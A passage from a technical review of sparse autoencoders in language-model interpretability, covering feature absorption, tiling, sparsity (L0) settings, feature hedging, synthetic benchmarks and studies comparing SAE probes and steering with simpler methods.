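They began by training ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, are enough to reconstruct any point. But a point halfway between the axes needs two of them active at 0.71 each, for an L1 penalty of 1.41, while a single latent pointing straight at it would have a penalty of 1. SAEs with 8 or 24 latents therefore reached slightly lower loss by "tiling" the circle, with each latent firing on its own arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens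 of them.

To see what this means for a whole dictionary, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model that Ari Brill had devised for the scaling of neural networks. If feature $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on feature $i$, including its sparsity cost, and $N$ is the dictionary size. Training, in this model, amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features so that the sum is as small as possible. The model assumes that every latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. It therefore excludes absorption and composition from the start, as the researchers acknowledge in the case of absorption.

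If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough to represent it. With $N$ latents, the loss is then lowest when each of the $N$ most common features has one latent. A larger dictionary therefore finds rarer features, which is what its users want. If feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that more latents can reduce falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, a power law like those that Anthropic and OpenAI observed.

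For curved features, the model assumes that each extra latent still helps a little, with $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss on a feature falls slowly and keeps rewarding extra tiles. The next latent goes wherever it lowers the total most, which may be a common curved feature that already has thousands. The outcome depends on which exponent is smaller:

| Condition | Loss falls as | Number of features found grows as |
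|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $N$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | $N^{-\beta}$ | $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent in the last cell is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. A single curved feature can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

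The loss follows a power law whether a larger dictionary is finding new features or tiling old ones, so a smooth scaling curve can't distinguish the two. The number of features found still rises with size even in the tiling case. Tiling would make larger dictionaries disappointing, but it would lower scores only on concepts that the SAE has cut into tiles. It explains falling scores on concepts such as gender less well than absorption does.

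### Whether real dictionaries tile

Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs, since they know neither exponent. They try to estimate $\alpha$ by sorting the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in a 16k SAE and −0.57 in a 32k one. They infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 from these slopes. But by their own formula the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which gives an $\alpha$ of −0.26 and −0.43. At face value, these values would put both SAEs in the good case, whatever the value of $\beta$.

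The corrected slope may still be wrong, because a latent's firing rate may differ from the frequency of the underlying feature. Michaud and colleagues list absorption, composition and tiling as possible causes. In the three-child example, absorption cuts the parent latent's firing rate from 25% to 10%. Similar drops among the most common latents would make the slope look flatter than that of the true feature distribution. A second estimate, which the researchers call highly speculative, uses the exponents from language-model scaling laws and gives an $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34.

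$\beta$ depends on the shape of the feature. SAEs trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis, in both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Varying distance corresponds to a feature that appears at different strengths, which is probably more realistic, and the researchers consider this the strongest argument against the bad case.

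They also looked for tiles directly. Latents that tile a small space should have neighbours with almost the same decoder direction. Few latents did in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they investigated, which had 262,000 latents, those neighbours were dead. In an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, although these could be plain duplicates. Heavy tiling therefore looks unlikely in the language-model SAEs that show falling benchmark scores, although this check would miss tiles that are spaced further apart.

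### Solutions that trap training

In the toy model, training favors absorption because it has a lower loss than the clean solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation, in which training gets stuck at a solution with a higher loss than necessary.

The paper's simplest example has two perpendicular features that appear one at a time, and two latents. One latent fires for both features, and its decoder column points halfway between them. The other latent is dead. The autoencoder reconstructs each feature as an equal mixture of the two, with a squared error of one half, so the total error is 1, although 0 is possible. Yet no change to the decoder alone lowers the loss, and neither does any small change to the encoder alone. The paper calls such a point a spurious partial minimum. It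 proves that one exists for every grouping that assigns two or more features to at least one latent, as long as some encoder can produce the grouping.

The theorem on absorption concerns a parent concept with several sub-concepts, such as "dog" and four breeds. If an encoder can make one latent fire for all four breeds, another encoder can make that latent fire for only three and give the fourth, say border collies, its own latent. The proof weakens the general latent relative to its threshold until the breed that activates it least no longer does, then adds a latent for that breed. Tang and colleagues connect this result to the earlier theorem and argue that training can get stuck in such a pattern.

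The theorem establishes less about absorption than the paper's language suggests. It shows that an encoder with the pattern exists, but doesn't show that training tends to find it. The analysis replaces the true loss with an approximation that has no sparsity penalty and assumes only one feature is active at a time. A parent and a child with separate directions can therefore never appear together, so the reduction in loss that drives absorption in the toy model can't arise. The theorem also doesn't require the breed's latent to carry a "dog" direction, whereas latent 1085 did carry a "starts with S" direction.

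The two explanations suggest different remedies. If SAEs are stuck, a better optimiser would help. Tang and colleagues report that restarting dead latents during training lowered the loss of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. If absorption has the lower loss, better optimisation will find it more reliably, and only a change to the objective, such as the one in Matryoshka SAEs, can give the clean solution the lower loss. Karvonen and colleagues observed that absorption increases with training time, which fits the second explanation better.

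Tang and colleagues prove that under their approximate loss, an SAE with more latents than there are features has many zero-loss solutions, some of which recover no true feature. Spare latents don't guarantee this failure. In a synthetic test with 1,000 features and 16,000 latents, a ReLU SAE matched none of the features closely, while a TopK SAE of the same size matched 85% of them. Tang and colleagues have no result on how absorption changes with dictionary size.

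### Overlap in place of strict hierarchy

The toy models and proofs use features deliberately arranged in a known hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues tested how well such a hierarchy describes the SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens. They treated each latent as the set of tokens that activate it and checked whether one set contains another.

A latent that took over tokens from a letter latent was almost never a true child of it. In 99.99% of cases, neither latent's set of tokens contained the other's, and about half of the absorbing latent's tokens did not belong to the letter. In one TopK SAE with 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 S tokens. A latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". The S latent responded roughly to an "s" near the start of a token, not strictly to the first letter.

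The main saving does not require a strict hierarchy. The experiment with imperfect co-occurrence produced partial absorption, and the colour and shape example works without either feature implying the other. But the arithmetic predicts less reliably when features overlap irregularly. In the three-child example, the parent latent's recall is exactly 1 minus the share of the parent's appearances that the children take over. In the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues studied, many absorbing latents each accounted for only about 1% of a letter latent's misses. Together they accounted for 50% to 71%, so a substantial share of the misses had some other cause.

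A similar calculation for the erasure tests would require counts of how often latents for names, pronouns and job titles take over from a general gender latent, in dictionaries of both 16,000 and 65,000 latents. These papers provide such counts only for spelling, so the toy models show that the training loss favors damaging general latents as a dictionary grows, but not how much of the fall in erasure scores this damage causes.

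## Whether sparsity settings or small dictionaries are also to blame

SAEBench compares dictionaries of different sizes at roughly the same L0. This isolates the effect of size only if the same L0 suits every size, and toy experiments suggest that larger dictionaries need a higher L0. An L0 that is too low makes latents mix concepts in dictionaries of any size, so the sparsity setting may cause some of the damage that researchers attribute to large dictionaries. Small dictionaries also have a separate problem, which becomes milder as dictionary size increases.

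### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of L0 on artificial activations made from five mutually orthogonal features. Each feature appeared on 40% of inputs, so an input had two active features on average. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. When the researchers lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, training moved away from it, and some of the shared feature mixed into the latents for each of the other four. When the correlation was negative, those four latents picked up a negative amount of the shared feature, and with no correlation there was no mixing. The mixing grew as L0 fell further, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

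Negative mixing could be common in language models because most concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

They also prove that mixing lowers the reconstruction loss in a case with two features, A and B, and an SAE that can activate only one latent per input. The numbers below are invented, but the set-up is theirs. In the clean solution, one latent points along A and the other along B. In the mixed solution, the latent for A points along A plus half of B.

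| Features present | Share of inputs | Squared error, clean latents | Squared error, mixed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 15% | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 10% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The clean latents leave out a feature whenever A and B appear together. The mixed latent makes a small error when A is alone but a much smaller one when both are present, so its average error is half that of the clean latents. It still fires only when A is present, so it would look like a detector for A, but increasing it to steer a model would also add B.

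Another theorem in the paper shows that the clean solution is not even a local minimum, since a small step towards mixing lowers the loss. This explains why an SAE that starts with the right latents loses them. The two-feature proof doesn't explain the negative mixing, though, because in its set-up any overlap between A and B favours a positive mixture. The trained SAEs probably differ because they have a constant offset, which the proof omits. The offset can add an average amount of a feature that the SAE leaves out, and the other latents can then adjust that amount up or down.

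### Wrong latents with a better score

A larger toy model had 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. At an L0 of 11, an SAE with 50 latents learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for common features were affected most.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE from the true features and also limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 inputs, its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong latents. The trained SAE also reconstructed better than the one built from the true features at other L0 values below 11.

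Researchers usually compare new types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they prefer the type with the lowest curve. In this toy model, that plot would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Dictionary size plays no part in the result, since both SAEs have exactly one latent per feature. A lower loss can therefore come with worse latents even without a larger dictionary.

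Raising L0 late in training did not fully repair the damage. An SAE that began with an L0 of 2 and rose gradually to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one that began at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features. If L0 has to change during training, it seems safer to start high.

### Looking for the right L0 in language models

Nobody knows how many features are active on a token in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder columns should overlap more. The measure is the average overlap between all pairs of columns,

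$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

where $m$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens, using layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $k$-sparse probing performance across more than 100 tasks peaked at an L0 of about 200. Just below this value, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise sharply.

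At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, probing F1 with 16 latents again peaked near the point where $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to jump. F1 ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, so the choice of L0 changes it by a few hundredths. The largest probing gap Chanin measured between the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope SAEs is about the same size, although the tasks and the number of latents differ.

$c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 that included its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend combining it with tests such as probing where labelled data exist.

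The researchers suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, they saw signs that some latents had become cleaner than at 200 while others had started to mix features. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, did much better at probing than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high, which also fits this idea.

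Other evidence from Gemma-2-2B suggests that the best L0 is much lower. In the absorption study, single Gemma Scope latents for first letters had their best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12. The layer 12 result above used 16 latents at a time. A higher L0 might make single latents fire on too many wrong tokens, while a classifier with 16 latents can cancel some of the errors. The figure of 200 is therefore reasonable evidence about probing with several latents, but weaker evidence about which L0 to choose when relying on one.

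Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They base this partly on a brief search of Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs, where L0 values below 100 were very common. The main chart of width trends in SAEBench covers L0 values from 40 to 200. If the right L0 is about 200, nearly all the SAEs in that chart are also too sparse.

### What a small dictionary gets wrong

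A dictionary can also have too few latents for its data. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are true features, and those features are correlated, it merges parts of them into the same latent. The reconstruction loss causes this merging, which they call feature hedging, and it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They argue that SAEs for language models almost certainly meet both conditions, because the models have more features than any dictionary has latents, and many of those features are correlated.

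The earlier example of a parent feature with three children shows how hedging works. With one latent for the parent alone and none for the children, the average squared error was 0.15. If that latent also adds 0.2 of each child whenever it fires, matching the one-in-five chance that a given child is present, the error drops to 0.12. It adds a little of every child because its activation doesn't depend on which one is present.

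This latent fires on every input that contains the parent, so it detects the parent perfectly. Its direction is slightly wrong, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the true one. When all three children have their own latents and absorption is complete, the parent latent's direction is correct, but it fires on only 40% of the inputs that contain the parent.

Enlarging the dictionary can therefore reduce hedging while creating more opportunities for absorption. Hedging arises because a feature has no latent of its own, so adding that latent removes the cause, but absorption can occur only once the specific latent exists. At intermediate sizes, both can affect the same general latent, which may contain parts of the child features that still lack latents and fail to fire on the child features that have them.

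The two faults also matter for different uses. A hedged latent is bad for precise edits because turning it up or down also changes related concepts. Hedging does less harm when the goal is to remove a broad concept with a few latents, because the latent still fires wherever the concept is present. Tests such as SCR with a small budget favor such latents, so a small dictionary can score well on them even if its features are no cleaner than a large one's.

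The best dictionary size should therefore vary with the concept and the task, which fits Leask and colleagues' mixed probing results on GPT-2. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the core reasons SAEs do worse than classifiers trained directly on labelled examples. If they are right, very large dictionaries should close part of that gap, unless absorption offsets the gain.

### Known features at a larger scale

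Toy models with a handful of features may exaggerate these effects. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger set of artificial activations with known features. Chanin used the same data to audit SAEBench.

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Its main properties imitate what researchers believe about language models:

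- A few features are common and most are rare. The intended frequencies range from 40% of inputs down to 0.05%.
- 10,880 of the features form 128 family trees, in which a child can appear only with its parent and two children of the same parent never appear together.
- Random correlations link features outside the trees as well as inside them.
- The features overlap, because there are far more of them than dimensions. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. By the researchers' estimate, a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

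They trained five types of SAE: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Each had 4,096 latents, and L0 ranged from 15 to 45. For each latent, they found the true feature with the most similar direction, then calculated an F1 score for how well the latent's firing predicts that feature.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Ordinary classifiers trained on the labelled activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect nearly all of these features, but the SAEs fail to extract some of it.

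Several patterns match those in language models. Matryoshka SAEs also score well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. Raising L0 makes latents fire on more of the cases they should, but also produces more false positives, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the strength of the random correlations, most types of SAE explained more of the variance in the activations, but their F1 scores fell slightly. Hedging would change the results in this direction, but the effect was small, and they think that the family trees (themselves an extreme form of correlation) and overlap between features probably mattered more. Correlation can ruin a dictionary in the toy models, but extra correlation of this kind did little harm on this larger and more varied data.

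### Better reconstruction from accidental overlaps

Matching Pursuit SAEs show yet another way for reconstruction to improve without better latents. An ordinary encoder compares all latents with the activation at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and chooses its latents one at a time:

1. Find the latent whose decoder direction matches the activation best.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
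3. Find the latent that best matches what is left, and repeat until $k$ steps are complete.

On the standard data, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of the five types but had poor F1 scores. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept L0 at 25 and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the same 16,384 features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less variance, as expected on a harder problem. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, even though their latents matched the true features less closely.

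The researchers infer that choosing latents step by step lets these SAEs use accidental overlaps between features. After each subtraction, some latent is likely to point partly along the remainder, even if the feature it represents is absent. Using that latent lowers the error but adds a false detection, and there are more chances for this when features overlap more.

Here the latents got worse as reconstruction improved, even though dictionary size and L0 were both fixed. A more powerful encoder therefore may not fix the problems of large dictionaries. This result doesn't explain those problems, because the SAEs in the size comparisons have ordinary encoders.

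### What known features can and cannot settle

In synthetic data, the true features are known, so researchers can tell whether a latent that doesn't fire has missed a feature or the feature is absent. In a language model, they have to rely on a probe or a set of labels instead, and errors in these can look like faults of the SAE. Synthetic data also let researchers change one property, such as overlap, while holding the rest fixed.

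The drawback is that someone has to choose those properties. SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction, so it has no curved features that a large dictionary could tile. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features or the right amounts of correlation, hierarchy and overlap, and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include.

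They describe the benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty, arguing that a type of SAE that fails on truly linear features is unlikely to work on a language model. The argument is persuasive about linearity, but the other settings are guesses. If the overlap or the correlations are stronger than in a real model, the synthetic problem could be harder in those respects.

The main limitation of SynthSAEBench for studying dictionary size is that all its SAEs have 4,096 latents, so it contains no sweep over size. The researchers deliberately chose a width well below the number of features because they expect any SAE for a language model to have far fewer latents than the model has features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the same data generator for SAEs with 16,384 latents and for SAEs with 4,096, but in separate experiments. The larger SAEs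 use 768 dimensions, while the experiment with the smaller ones varies the dimensions from 256 to 1,536 to study overlap. A sweep over size would be feasible, since training one SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a high-end AI chip.

### Separating width from L0

*Sparse but Wrong* directly tests how dictionary size and L0 interact. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the toy data, which has 50 features. They expected these SAEs to learn the 25 most common features, an average of 7.6 of which are active at once. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, compared with 11 for the full-sized dictionary. Even near 7.6, they contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own, as expected from hedging.

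Dictionary size and L0 each matter separately in the toy model. An SAE with 50 latents fails if L0 is too low, and one with 25 latents is imperfect even at its best L0. Comparing different sizes at the same L0 can therefore be unfair. An L0 of 7.6 is ideal for the small SAE but gives the large one too few active latents, so the small SAE has an advantage that would disappear if the large one had a higher L0.

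This biases comparisons of real dictionaries more when the extra features are more common. If a dictionary learns features in order of frequency, its best L0 is the sum of their frequencies. Michaud and colleagues found that latent frequencies in one 16k Gemma Scope SAE fall roughly as rank to the power −0.74. If the features themselves follow that curve, going from 16k to 65k latents would raise the best L0 by nearly half. If frequency instead falls in proportion to 1/rank, the best L0 would rise by only about 13%. These are rough estimates, because absorption and other distortions change how often latents fire.

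The target L0 values in SAEBench double at each step, so comparing a 65k SAE with a 16k SAE at the next lower L0 would more than make up for either increase. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare the sizes at equal L0, and *Sparse but Wrong* varies L0 on language models at only one width. Neither compares each size at its own best L0, so part of the reported decline could come from using the same L0 at every size. This possibility is consistent with the SAEBench beta result that smaller SAEs did better at low L0 when the test removed only a few latents.

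Too low an L0 is unlikely to account for the whole decline. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs generally improve on SCR as they grow, although they have similar limits on L0. If too low an L0 were enough to make larger dictionaries worse, Matryoshka SAEs should have declined too. Absorption also lowers the loss under any L1 penalty, however weak.

In TopK SAEs, the effects of a low L0 and a larger dictionary are hard to separate even in principle, because absorption improves reconstruction only when too few latents are active to represent every feature separately. A low L0 creates that shortage, and a larger dictionary adds the specific latents that can fire in place of a general one.

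## What studies of probing, steering and unlearning show

Most studies of practical use compare SAEs with simpler methods, such as a classifier trained directly on a language model's activations, and the SAEs often do worse. That is a reason to doubt their value, but a study of one dictionary size can't show whether a larger or smaller dictionary would have done better. One probing study compared sizes on the same language model and found that size made little difference. The main steering studies don't compare sizes, so they provide no direct evidence that larger dictionaries steer worse.

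### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents help train better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of their experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, another public collection of SAEs.

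Their SAE probes work like SAEBench's $k$-sparse probes, except that they read the latents at the last token of a text instead of averaging over tokens. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the original activation, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored every probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

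The researchers imitated a careful user, who would try several kinds of probe and keep whichever did best on validation data. For each task, they chose the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its test AUC, then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Extra candidates can lower test performance because a probe sometimes does best on validation data by luck.

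Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. They had expected SAE probes to do better in these conditions, since a few meaningful latents might leave less room for overfitting. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Flipping labels also corrupts the validation data, so for that test they compared logistic regression directly with a 128-latent probe on a 16k SAE.

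### Size mattered less than sparsity

Before choosing three dictionary sizes, the researchers trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 and compared the probes' average AUC. Smaller dictionaries did best when they averaged over the other settings, but they called the relationship minimal. A higher L0 clearly helped, and so did using more latents in the probe. They therefore took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of those sizes and trained probes on 16 or 128 latents.

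This comparison uses the same language model, layer and tasks throughout, and its largest dictionary has 64 times as many latents as its smallest. It gives little support to the claim that larger SAEs are worse at probing. Chanin likewise found that a 16k and a 65k SAE had the same score with one latent on sae-probes, which also uses 113 datasets. The advantage of a high L0 fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that probing performance with several latents peaked at an L0 of about 200.

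The averages could still hide an effect of dictionary size, because they combine probes that use few latents with probes that use many. There is good reason to expect a larger dictionary to do worse with one latent but better with a hundred, which could leave its average unchanged.

### Lost information and spread-out information

A single latent can detect a concept poorly because the SAE has lost the information, which is then missing from the reconstruction. The information can also be spread over many latents, so that the reconstruction still contains the concept but no single latent tracks it well. Absorption, as in the case of "short", is one form of spreading.

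The two cases differ in what a probe on many latents can do. Suppose a linear probe with weights $w$ detects the concept from the reconstruction. Substituting the decoder's formula for $\hat{x}$ gives

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. This is also a linear probe on the latents, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on latent $i$. Anything that a linear probe can read from the reconstruction, another linear probe can therefore read from the full set of latents, however thinly the SAE has spread it. If a well-trained probe on all the latents fails where a probe on the original activation succeeds, the SAE has lost the information, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

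Comparing probes of different sizes can therefore help to separate the two causes. The AUC values below are invented.

| Condition of the concept | One latent | 128 latents | All latents | Original activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clean latent | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spread out | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mostly lost | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, so they should lose less information, but splitting and absorption also spread a concept over more latents as the dictionary grows. If this spreading is the main problem, probes that use one latent should score worse as dictionaries grow, while probes that use many latents should score the same or better. Chanin's pair of Gemma Scope SAEs partly fits this prediction, because the smaller SAE's lead on SAEBench's datasets was narrower with five latents than with one.

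Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes using more latents did better, which suggests that many concepts were spread over multiple latents. Even with 128 latents, the probes usually did worse than the baselines. The remaining gap could come from lost information, concepts spread over more than 128 latents, or overfitting. The researchers did not train probes on all the latents, but they cite work by Gallifant and colleagues in which such probes beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets. In that comparison, however, the SAE probes used every token of a text, while the ordinary probes used only one.

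### A latent for "living room" in English

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. In the 131k SAE with an L0 of 114, a single latent did this in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English version and did not fire at all on the French one.

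This was one of eight tasks in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. Others used altered names, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse under these changes than ordinary logistic regression. To test whether the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by relevance on three tasks, then removed the least relevant first. On the "living room" task and one other, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 compared with keeping all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the change in the data. The researchers conclude that the third task, identifying whether a historical figure was a politician, needs all eight latents.

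The English-only latent comes from one SAE, and the researchers did not look for the same concept in a smaller one, so we can't tell whether dictionary size is the cause. A larger dictionary has room for a separate latent in each language, but size alone does not make latents specific to one language. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent came from a dictionary with at least a million latents, and it fired on text in several languages.

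A 1-million-latent SAE produced one of the study's best results for SAEs. One of its latents fires on ungrammatical text, and it reached an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that people have labeled as grammatical or not. When the latent disagreed with a label, the label often looked wrong. A majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression. The three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full test set.

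A probe with many weights can learn errors in its training labels, but the researchers used the labels only to select this latent, not to train it. The result also shows that a very large dictionary can retain a useful latent for a broad concept. It does not show that the larger dictionary was better, because the researchers ran this test only on the latent from that SAE.

### Weak baselines and better reconstruction

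Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on a single dataset. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and the ordinary probes used the highest value of each entry in the original activation. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the second method is a poor baseline, because a single entry of an activation rarely means anything by itself.

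SAE probes that used the highest value across all tokens beat the best last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. Their share of wins fell to 8.7% when the comparison added a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to attend to and let both sides choose between one token and many. How good an SAE looks therefore depends partly on how much effort researchers put into the baseline. Comparing a large SAE with a small one avoids this problem because it doesn't require a baseline.

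Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types of SAE from the SAEBench suite, all with 16k latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Newer types did slightly better at probing in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they write that newer types reconstruct better at the same sparsity, but that reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks people care about. Lower loss again brought little practical benefit, this time among SAEs with the same dictionary size.

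Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts outside the training distribution. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a third party's notes on the work, the linear probes were almost perfect on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

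Partly because of this result, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Their main finding compares SAEs with linear probes rather than comparing SAEs of different sizes. It weakens the case for using SAEs as detectors but doesn't show which size to choose.

### Steering with a latent picked by its description

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts and steering a model. They used two layers from each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The SAE method used the latent each description belonged to.

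To steer, they added a multiple of the latent's decoder column to the activation while the model answered ten general instructions. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets nothing. This makes steering hard, because pushing more strongly on any method's direction made the model follow instructions less well. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on the other five.

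The table averages their results over the two layers of each model. Detection scores are AUCs. For "difference in means", the direction is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it.

| Method | Detection, 2B model | Detection, 9B model | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, latent picked by description | 0.745 | 0.645 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
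| SAE, latent picked with labelled examples | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.149 | 0.165 |
| Difference in means | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Prompting | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.715 | 1.074 |

Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, was by far the best at steering. Fine-tuning also did well. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, averaged 0.615. Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering, averaged 0.543. SAEs averaged 0.165.

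The SAEs had 16k latents for the 2B model and 131k for the 9B model. In the first row, the larger dictionary looks much worse at detection, but the language model, layers and concepts changed along with the size. In the second row, where the researchers used labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, both dictionaries detected concepts about equally well. Good detectors usually existed in both, so the problem was probably the automatically written descriptions. The steering scores hardly differ, but because so much else changed, this does not show that size has no effect.

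Choosing a latent that better detects a concept did not improve steering. Steering uses only the latent's decoder column, so a latent can fire reliably on text about baseball without making the model write about baseball when someone increases its activation.

### How the choice of latent changes the verdict

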